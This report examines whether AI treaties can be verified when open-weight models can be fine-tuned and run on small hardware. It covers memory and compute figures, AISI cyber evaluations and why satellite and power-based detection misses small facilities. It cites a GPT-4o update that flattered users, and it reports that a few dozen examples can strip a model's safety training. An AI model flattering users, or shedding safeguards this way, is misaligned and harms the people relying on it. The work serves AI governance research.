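# Verifying AI agreements when fine-tuning and inference need little compute

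## Why verification has focused on large training runs

In an international agreement on AI, verification means giving one party evidence that another is following the rules. Researchers have proposed several such agreements, mostly aimed at the most capable models. The proposals rely heavily on the fact that training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, at a site that is hard to hide. Adapting and running a model that someone else has published takes far less hardware, sometimes a single computer, and it is much less clear that anyone could verify compliance with rules on these activities.

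### Building, adapting and running a model

Current AI models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights: software gives the network examples, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process thousands or millions of times. Pre-training is the long first run, on data taken largely from the internet. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning, which continues training on a comparatively small amount of data, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to scores on its outputs. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs.

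These activities need very different amounts of computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies training as the most compute-intensive part of development and says that later enhancements such as fine-tuning typically need much less. Inference for a single answer needs even less, but inference as a whole uses most of the world's AI compute because popular services answer so many people.

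Analysts measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The usual unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. A reasonable working assumption is that an H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 of them reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and one would need nearly 800 years. The unit measures arithmetic speed but not memory or the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter for large runs.

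An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers, where it can monitor for misuse and reverse a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the closed model GPT-4o was excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month. Users of an open-weight model can also turn off any filter that came with it and fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

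### Checking, enforcing, and what to regulate

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that raise one party's confidence that another is complying, typically by detecting violations. Enforcement is separate and consists of preventing or punishing violations. In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance and refers apparent breaches to states for enforcement, mainly through the UN Security Council. Some hardware would both verify and enforce, since a chip built to block forbidden work also provides evidence that the work did not happen.

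Rules can apply to training (what a developer may create, and after which tests) or to deployment (who may run a model, and for what). In most industries, rules govern how a product is used, and Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the deployment of AI too. They think such rules are inadequate alone, for two reasons. First, individual copies of a model run on so little hardware, and spread so easily through publication or theft, that regulators could not reliably find them all. Second, even small-scale use can do great damage, as when one person uses one copy to design a pathogen. They propose adding rules on the creation of dangerous models, where regulators can see the hardware. The difficulty of detecting small-scale use was therefore part of the original argument for monitoring training.

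### The case for monitoring compute

Sastry and colleagues base that argument partly on three properties of compute. It is detectable because a large cluster uses a lot of power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm or dataset. It is also quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory, while no comparable measure exists for a research team's talent.

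The last property is concentrated supply. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to print the chips. With so few factories, a verifier could in principle follow every new chip from production to its installation in a known building.

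Compute is easier to verify than the other inputs to AI because it is bulky and fairly specialised, so checking it intrudes on fewer unrelated activities. Electricity use also leaves a large footprint, but electricity powers many other things. Datasets and algorithms are easy to hide because they fit on a drive. However, Scher and Thiergart claim only that the size of a pre-training run is "sometimes a proxy for risk".

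In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) turned these ideas into a design that later work draws on heavily. A "Prover" trains models, and a "Verifier" wants to know whether the training broke any rules. Software built into each data-centre chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The Prover keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, match each snapshot to a transcript, and repeat parts of the computation to check that the transcript would have produced the snapshot. Monitoring of the chip supply chain is meant to stop anyone from amassing chips that inspectors do not know about.

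Shavit deliberately excluded consumer devices from monitoring, because enforcing rules exhaustively at the hardware level would mean policing what individuals do on their own computers, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit acknowledges that small models, and fine-tuned versions of large ones, can do substantial harm without using monitored chips, and that if a forbidden training run succeeds, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on gaming hardware.

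### Declared and undeclared compute

The most developed framework comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They adapted it from the IAEA, whose inspectors check that a state's declarations are correct and that they are complete. Owners and users of large amounts of AI compute would have to declare what they own and what they do with it, preferably through technology that keeps models and data secret. Declared compute is hardware whose existence and use the verifier has been told about; undeclared compute is the rest. The verifier then has four things to establish:

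- that declared work happened as described (subgoal 1A);
- that the work, so described, complies with the rules (1B);
- that declared clusters did no other large-scale work on the side (2A);
- that nobody has a large undeclared cluster, including one made up of scattered chips (2B).

If all four subgoals are met, no large-scale violation has taken place. A cheater will look for the weakest check, so a regime is about as strong as that check. Researchers have begun to organise technical work around these subgoals, though unevenly. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records a cluster's network traffic to support subgoals 1A and 2A, but leaves the search for undeclared compute out of scope.

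The framework depends on the term "large-scale", which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months. They suggest that a practical threshold might be higher still, perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips. They argue against a lower threshold partly because verification would be more intrusive. A hundred high-end gaming cards have the computing power of about 33 H100s, so a verifier concerned with tens of AI chips would have to make sure that nobody anywhere was secretly assembling a hundred gaming cards. Many verification methods also rely on sampling and approximation, which are too imprecise to distinguish a small violation from noise.

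They see this limit as partly good, because it restrains governments, but concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. Two of their methods, security features inside chips and taps on the network between them, might extend to small deployments of a frontier model by keeping its weights encrypted everywhere except on monitored chips. This could work only if the weights have never leaked, so it would not help with a model already stored on thousands of private drives.

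### The problem, premise by premise

The difficulty for training limits comes down to a short argument:

1. Parties can verify rules on activities that need a great deal of compute.
2. People can adapt and run published weights with little compute.
3. Some serious harms need only the adaptation and use of an existing model.
4. So a verified limit on training does not cover those harms.

The claim that rules on large-scale compute can be verified is more a forecast than a finding. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify such rules, but expect that cheaters could evade chip-based and sensor-based methods until research has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart worry about distributed training, in which several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each jointly carry out one large run. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that as violations require less compute, monitoring known facilities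 and tracking new chips remain feasible, at rising cost, while finding hidden facilities is the first method to fail. Their analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer hardware.

Evidence for the second premise has grown stronger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models and hardware, estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card could run models as capable as the best ones from six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because small open models are often tuned to do well on benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. However, serving a popular model to thousands of people at once still takes a data centre, so mass deployment remains about as visible as training.

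How much harm people can do by adapting and using existing models depends on the kind of harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that thousands of open text models exist in versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Producing synthetic abuse material is a serious harm that clearly requires no new frontier training. This is less certain for harms that depend on deep expertise, such as building a biological weapon. Models seem to acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and some experiments that filtered dangerous biology out of the pre-training data left models with markedly less knowledge of it, although one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. If fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge a model already has, the original training run still determines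 much of the danger.

A cap on training would restrict the models that developers could publish in future, but it would not affect models published before it took effect or later models small enough to fall under it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main threshold regimes in current law and finds that none imposes obligations on inference, even though developers can now gain capability at that stage by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses a lot of compute for inference. Ansari also rates twenty inference-stage controls for commercial providers and notes that privately run open models limit their coverage.

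Baker and colleagues do not expect any limit to hold indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification at the frontier as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. On this view, the size of the gap depends a good deal on how capable published models are when an agreement begins.

### Three test cases

In each of three example cases, someone downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it for a purpose the agreement forbids, and runs the result. The first person uses chips in a declared data centre that is also running thousands of other jobs. The second uses an eight-chip server in an office, which draws about ten kilowatts. The third uses a personal computer with one gaming graphics card.

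Verification built for large training runs covers the hardware in data centres, but a job using only a few chips there could easily fall within its margin of error. An office server is hundreds of times smaller than anything its owner would have to declare. The designers of these verification systems chose to exclude personal computers.

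## What it takes to run and fine-tune an open model

Whether an office server or a personal computer can run a given open-weight model depends mostly on how much memory the machine has, and less on its arithmetic speed. This complicates rules that measure hardware in H100-equivalents, a unit based on arithmetic speed.

### Memory for inference

A processor can produce text at a useful speed only if the model's weights sit in memory it can read quickly. When counting weights, engineers usually call them parameters, and the minimum memory follows from the count:

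memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, long the usual precision, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB of memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so the model needs two of them.

Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding its weights. The software divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scaling factor for each block, and replaces each weight with a short code. With 4 bits there are 16 possible codes, and the same model takes 35 GB. The scaling factors add a little, and *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) puts the total at 38 GB. That is slightly too much for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory, but it fits on one H100 or on a desktop computer whose graphics processor can use 64 GB of memory.

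Running a model takes working memory in addition to the memory that holds its weights. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation to avoid recomputing them. In a typical 70-billion-parameter model, this takes about a third of a megabyte per token, or 10 GB for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. Everyone using a machine shares one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own working memory.

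### The largest open models

The most capable open-weight models are much bigger than 70 billion parameters. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names four Chinese models among the leaders: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 TB. The actual files take up 1.56 TB because, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K3* guide, Moonshot stores most of the weights in 4 bits and the rest in 16. Moonshot also trained the model to work at this precision, so the 4-bit version is the original rather than a degraded copy.

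The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, so K3 as published needs two such servers. The *Kimi K3* instructions for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips.

Further compression lets K3 run on smaller machines but makes it less accurate. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, offers a 594 GB version that needs about 610 GB of memory. A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, linked to a second machine with 128 GB, can run it. This version's first choice for the next token matches the original's 79% of the time, compared with 90% for an 861 GB version. Unsloth calls the smaller one "surprisingly usable". Featherless, which sells access to K3 on its own servers, advises against anything below 861 GB because coding and using software tools degrade too much. Each company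 has a commercial reason for its view. They agree that no consumer graphics card can hold K3, and even eight of the largest cards together have only about half the memory needed for the smallest published version.

K3, like most large open models, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to "experts", small networks that sit side by side in each layer. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, which reproduces Moonshot's description, there are 896 experts, and a routing network selects 16 of them for each token. Only about 104 billion parameters, or 3.7% of the total, are used for any one token. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter per token (a multiplication and an addition), so K3 needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. That is only one and a half times as much as an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model needs, although K3 has forty times as many weights.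 However, all 896 experts have to stay in memory, because the next token may use different ones and the software cannot predict which.

This design suits desktop computers that have a lot of fairly slow memory, and several capable models now fit on them. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 753 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. In August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Hugging Face's *GLM 5.3 MLX* page lists compressed versions from 322 GB upwards. Those of up to 4 bits fit on a single 512 GB Mac Studio, though the 4-bit one fits with little room to spare. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, and would take about 276 GB at 4 bits.

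| Model and precision | Total parameters | Active per token | Memory for weights | A machine that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical small open model, 4 bits | 32 billion | 32 billion | 16 GB | One gaming card |
| Ordinary 70-billion model, 4 bits | 70 billion | 70 billion | 35–38 GB | One H100, or a 64 GB desktop |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 2 bits | 320 billion | 18 billion | 109 GB | One 128 GB desktop |
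| GLM-5.3, 2 bits | 753 billion | 40 billion | 322 GB | One 512 GB desktop |
| Kimi K3, 2 bits | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 861 GB | One server with eight H200s |
| Kimi K3, as published | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | Two servers with eight H200s each |

### Speed

For a single user, memory also limits the speed. The processor must read every active weight once to produce one token, so the highest possible speed is the memory's reading rate divided by the size of the active weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, Vinjam and Narukulla calculate a limit of 10 or 11 tokens a second on an Apple M4 Max chip that reads 400 GB a second, and about 90 on an H100, which reads 3,350 GB a second. By the same calculation, an RTX 5090 reading about 1,800 GB a second could produce at most 110 tokens a second from a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

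Real speeds are lower than theoretical limits. Morishige (2026), in *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash*, measured the model, which Z.ai had released four days earlier, on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. The 2-bit version produced 17.7 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read but below the theoretical limit of roughly 45 for this machine and model. With eight conversations running at once, the total rose to 64 tokens a second, but each conversation slowed to about 8.

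Heavy compression did little harm in these tests. The 2-bit model solved all five programming problems and passed all 49 accompanying tests. Working as an agent that read files, edited them and ran tests by itself, it fixed three planted bugs in 72 seconds. It failed to choose the right tool from a list of more than forty, which could matter for some automated work. These are small tests by one person, but they used ordinary software and a machine that fits on a desk.

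Unsloth reports that K3 generates about 20 tokens a second for one conversation on Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. K3 can also run from a server's ordinary memory, where Featherless calculates a limit of 11 tokens a second. It expects the real speed to be well below that, but good enough for overnight jobs. Linking desktop computers mainly adds memory. In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds some of the model's layers and each token passes through the machines one after another, so a single answer arrives no faster than it would from one machine with enough memory.

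### Prices

In September 2026, Featherless put the price of a server with eight H200 chips at $320,000 to $420,000. Renting costs a median of $4.29 per chip per hour, with offers as low as $3.00, so at the median price a server costs about $34 an hour or $25,000 a month. Featherless has an incentive to quote high prices because it sells an alternative, but even if the true price were somewhat lower, the buyer would more likely be a company than a hobbyist. Renting a server for an afternoon is cheap, though it involves a cloud provider who could question the customer.

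At the cheap end of the market, Epoch AI listed the RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in August 2025. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make it easy to run quantised models on such hardware. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that local inference avoids the monitoring that is possible on a cloud service.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Training takes more memory than inference because the software has to track how each weight should change. In the standard method, each parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight, 2 bytes for its gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment), and 12 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, not counting the intermediate results of the computation. An eight-chip H200 server has 1,128 GB, so full fine-tuning would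 need a second server or memory-saving techniques. The same calculation gives 45 TB for K3, which is the memory of more than 300 H200s.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and learns a correction, stored as two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the adapted model uses W + BA. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 67 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold only 262,144 weights, 0.4% as many. Training needs gradients and running averages only for those. Since the original weights never change, they can also be kept in 4-bit form, and LoRA used this way is called QLoRA. It was first demonstrated in 2023, when it was used to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB card.

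| Method, for 70 billion parameters | Original weights | Added for training | Total before intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 140 GB | 980 GB | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA with 16-bit weights | 140 GB | about 5 GB | about 145 GB |
| LoRA with 4-bit weights | 35 GB | about 5 GB | about 40 GB |

LoRA can change a model less than full fine-tuning can, so it is less suited to teaching a model a large body of new material. It works well for changing a model's style or its willingness to answer. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the changes it makes fit in a file of about half a gigabyte, so one person can do the training and share the result with anyone who has the original model. However, the training still requires a machine that can hold the original model, even one as large as K3.

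The computation is modest. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token: 2 to run the model forwards and 4 to work backwards through it and calculate the gradients. Fine-tuning 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 800 books, therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed finishes this fine-tuning job in about 29 hours. At the median rental price for an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed, the job costs about $125. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 240,000 times the compute the job uses. A gaming card has about a third of an H100's computing power, so it could fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on the same data in about 40 hours.

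Removing a model's safeguards takes much less data than that. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. Gomes also cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. European guidelines place duties on someone who modifies a model only if the modification is significant, and Gomes notes that these changes are far too small to qualify.

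### Where post-training gets expensive

Reinforcement learning can take far more compute because the model has to generate its own training data. It makes many attempts at each task, an automatic check or another model scores them, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. With 10,000 tasks, 16 attempts per task and 20,000 tokens per attempt, the model generates 3.2 billion tokens at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, then trains on them at 6. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the total is about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, more than forty times the fine-tuning example. This would take one H100 52 days and eight H100s about a week. The actual times would be longer, because generating text uses a chip's arithmetic units much less efficiently than training does.

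A small reinforcement-learning run can be done on an office server, but leading developers work at a much larger scale, with tasks that may take an agent hours. The gains can be substantial. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same pre-trained model as GLM-5.2, so its improvement came from post-training. For a verifier, "post-training" therefore covers both a $125 job that nobody could notice and projects that may occupy a good part of a data centre.

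### How far open models lag

Cheap hardware matters less if the models that run on it are poor. In July 2026, AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI models, published a direct measurement of open models' hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, that range from beginner to expert level. It also uses simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

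GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 and the best open model at the time, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, a lag of four months. On the simulated network it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of less than seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and the testers asked again.

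The gap may be larger than four to seven months. The simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI regards the comparison based on them as weaker evidence because it used few networks. The closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also made an unusually big jump in April 2026, and AISI does not take its result to mean that open models will soon repeat it. A later test supports this caution. AISI and its American counterpart asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's code, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but came far behind the leading American models. But the gap could also be smaller, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and so probably underestimated them slightly.

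Outside hacking, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put the general gap at four to eight months. That roughly agrees with Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026. A gap of a few months is much shorter than the time it takes to negotiate or even amend a treaty.

Models small enough for a single gaming card lag further behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to twelve months, but that estimate is now more than a year old, and there seems to be no newer one based on the same method. In Epoch's data, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. A 2026 forecast implies a longer lag. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called the prediction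 conservative. If GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gaming cards would then be about 21 months behind the closed frontier.

Desktop machines with more memory may be able to run models much closer to the frontier. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3-Flash scores 63.4 on DeepSWE, a test of programming ability. Moonshot lists scores of 67.0 for GPT-5.5 and 59.0 for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same test. GLM-5.3-Flash came out four months after GPT-5.5, and Morishige had it running on a desktop within days.

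That comparison overstates the desktop's performance, partly because Z.ai tested the full-precision model and Morishige ran a compressed one. It also leaves out the time the model takes to reason. Current models reach their best scores by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Z.ai allowed up to 163,840 tokens per question on one of its tests. At 17.7 tokens a second, generating that many would take more than two and a half hours. When Morishige set the model to its maximum reasoning effort, ten short language tasks took 29 minutes, against 98 seconds at the lowest setting, and the model used up its whole allowance on one task without producing an answer. A person with a single desktop can therefore run a model of nearly frontier quality, but has to limit its reasoning or wait much longer for answers.

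### What harm small machines could support

In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images. Puri broke documented past cases into the pieces of text, images or audio that an AI model would have to generate. Puri then estimated the computing power needed for each piece, using measurements of models with under 30 billion parameters on a V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Since details such as message length and image size were uncertain, Puri ran many simulations with different values.

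For every campaign, a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra desktop chip could supply enough compute for much of the estimated range. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, exceeded even the highest estimates. Such low requirements are plausible for text. One of the historical cases, a campaign around the Brexit referendum, involved perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 posts come to 5 million tokens, which Morishige's desktop could generate in under a day.

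According to these figures, a shortage of computing power would not stop such campaigns, though they might still fail for other reasons. Puri concedes that it is "not totally proven" that models this small are good enough, but cites supporting evidence from an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages that persuaded people about as well as many larger models did. A fraudster also needs targets, accounts and a way to collect the money, which estimates of computing power don't cover. The study also leaves out biological weapons, where the quality of the model is likely to matter much more than the number of tokens.

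Compute thresholds low enough to cover these harmful campaigns would also cover ordinary uses of AI. Puri measured the computing power needed for both in the same way. The ordinary uses included protein-structure prediction, call transcription and the training of recommendation systems, and each one needed more computing power than any of the campaigns.

### One copy and many copies

All of these figures are for one copy of a model or a handful. Serving millions of people, or running thousands of agents at once, still takes a great deal of hardware. This is the main argument that compute still matters for governing AI, even though capable models can run on a desk.

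A data-centre server can read the weights once and use them for many conversations together, but its arithmetic speed and working memory limit how many it can handle. Suppose a server with eight chips can run 100 agents at 20 tokens a second each, a plausible figure for a large mixture-of-experts model. Then 10,000 agents need 100 servers, which hold 800 chips and draw about a megawatt. A million simultaneous conversations need 10,000 servers and about 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. Spending by the big developers is consistent with this scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, for training and inference together, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the median rental price, that would rent about a million H200s for the quarter.

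Uses of AI whose effect grows with the number of copies running, such as replacing much of a country's office work or doing the research of a large laboratory, therefore still need large facilities. Puri agrees that this holds for mass surveillance and swarms of autonomous drones but, like Sastry and colleagues, makes an exception for one person designing a pathogen.

The reply is also weak in the middle of the range. The 800 chips in the example fall short of the "thousands" that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale use, but 10,000 agents running continuously could do a lot of damage. The person directing them doesn't have to own any chips. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack, using up to 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's advertised prices and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lower price, a thousand attempts would cost less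 than a gaming card did in 2025. The work would still run in a data centre, where a verifier could in principle see it, but it would be mixed in with other customers' traffic.

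## How small a computing facility can be before inspectors miss it

An office server or desktop computer that runs an open model is undeclared compute unless its owner has reported it. Researchers have proposed several ways to find undeclared compute, but they had data centres in mind, and most of the methods depend on traces that fade as a site gets smaller. The exceptions track the chips rather than the building.

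### What the search methods depend on

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods, most with precedents in arms control or the policing of financial crime. A state can use five of them without the suspected country's consent: satellite and aerial imaging, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and informants. Inspections need that country's permission, and tracking functions inside chips need the manufacturers' cooperation.

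Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment too big to fit indoors, which satellite images can show. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts recognise modern AI data centres by their cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. They usually learn roughly where to look from news reports or company announcements, and they check details against building and air-quality permits. When a building hides the equipment, infrared images can also show the heat.

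Power records are useful because most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than by night, while a data centre's demand is high and nearly constant. A verifier can get the records only with the utility's cooperation or by espionage, and they don't include power that the operator generates itself.

Sales, customs and bank records can reveal only chips that have been bought and shipped. A verifier can compare a country's chip imports with the facilities it has declared, and banks can flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Customs data already show roughly where the world's AI hardware is. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, but a single server is too small to affect figures like these.

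Informants can report things that leave no outside trace. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports of financial violations. Three informants shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. But this method only works if someone who knows about the site is willing to talk. Builders, technicians and neighbours may all know about a large data centre, while an office server may be known only to its owner.

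Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications or place sensors near a suspected site to detect vibration and noise from its cooling. Interception is of limited use because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network. Sensors have to be close to the site, so agencies can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. Inspectors also need to know which site to visit. The New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, which was workable for known missile bases but would cover only a small fraction of thousands of ordinary commercial buildings.

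### The enforcement breaking point

How small a facility these methods can find is the question behind Koopmanschap and Barten's study, published in July 2026. They start from the principle that any hardware capable of violating an agreement must be under a control regime, and divide the task into three sub-problems:

- preventing escape from the control regime, so that monitored facilities do nothing forbidden;
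- preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, so that new chips go only to monitored facilities;
- detecting hidden capacity, so that existing chips outside the regime come under it or are dismantled.

A policy's "enforcement breaking point" is the amount of compute below which it no longer solves the sub-problem it is meant to solve. As algorithms improve, a dangerous capability takes less compute, so an agreement has to cover ever smaller facilities. As that requirement falls, the policy with the highest breaking point fails first.

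Control of monitored facilities will probably remain effective even when the facilities are small, because inspectors and instruments check each chip individually. A lower size threshold does bring in more facilities, which costs more. Monitors may struggle to distinguish a forbidden job from a permitted one, but if the monitoring leaves doubts, inspectors can have the power cut off without settling which it is.

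New chips also remain controllable, because few factories can make them. In the worst case, the parties can halt production. Secret factories become more feasible if older, simpler chips are enough for a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even then, a secret factory would be bigger and easier to find than the secret data centre it supplied.

Detection has no such fallback. Koopmanschap and Barten follow the visible signs of a data centre down through three sizes:

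| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few outdoor condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings have units of this kind |

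The smallest of these facilities fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside of a facility, and the aircraft need access to the country's airspace.

Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. A verifier would also have to distinguish them from other steady users of power. At 10 MW these include smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines (the United States alone has at least 137 of these mines). At 100 kW they include a good part of the millions of mid-sized businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations.

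Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection gets much harder below that size, and it is the first of the three sub-problems to become unsolvable. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its operator were hiding it, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

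The 10 MW figure is uncertain because it rests mainly on one open-source project, a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below, but the sample included only four below 10 MW, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. The program was therefore not tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, some large sites are harder to recognise than the figure implies. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

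Despite this uncertainty, satellites would miss an eight-chip office server. It draws about 10 kilowatts, a thousandth of the power at which detection starts to fail, so even a tenfold improvement in satellite detection would be far from enough to find it.

### What counts of chips can show

Anyone who knew how many chips existed, and where most of them were, could at least put a ceiling on what was hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten attempt this with estimates from Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch could attribute 15.7 million to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of this remainder is traceable with more work, which leaves perhaps a million chips unaccounted for and so a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. (They call the units chips,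 but Epoch's totals are in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.)

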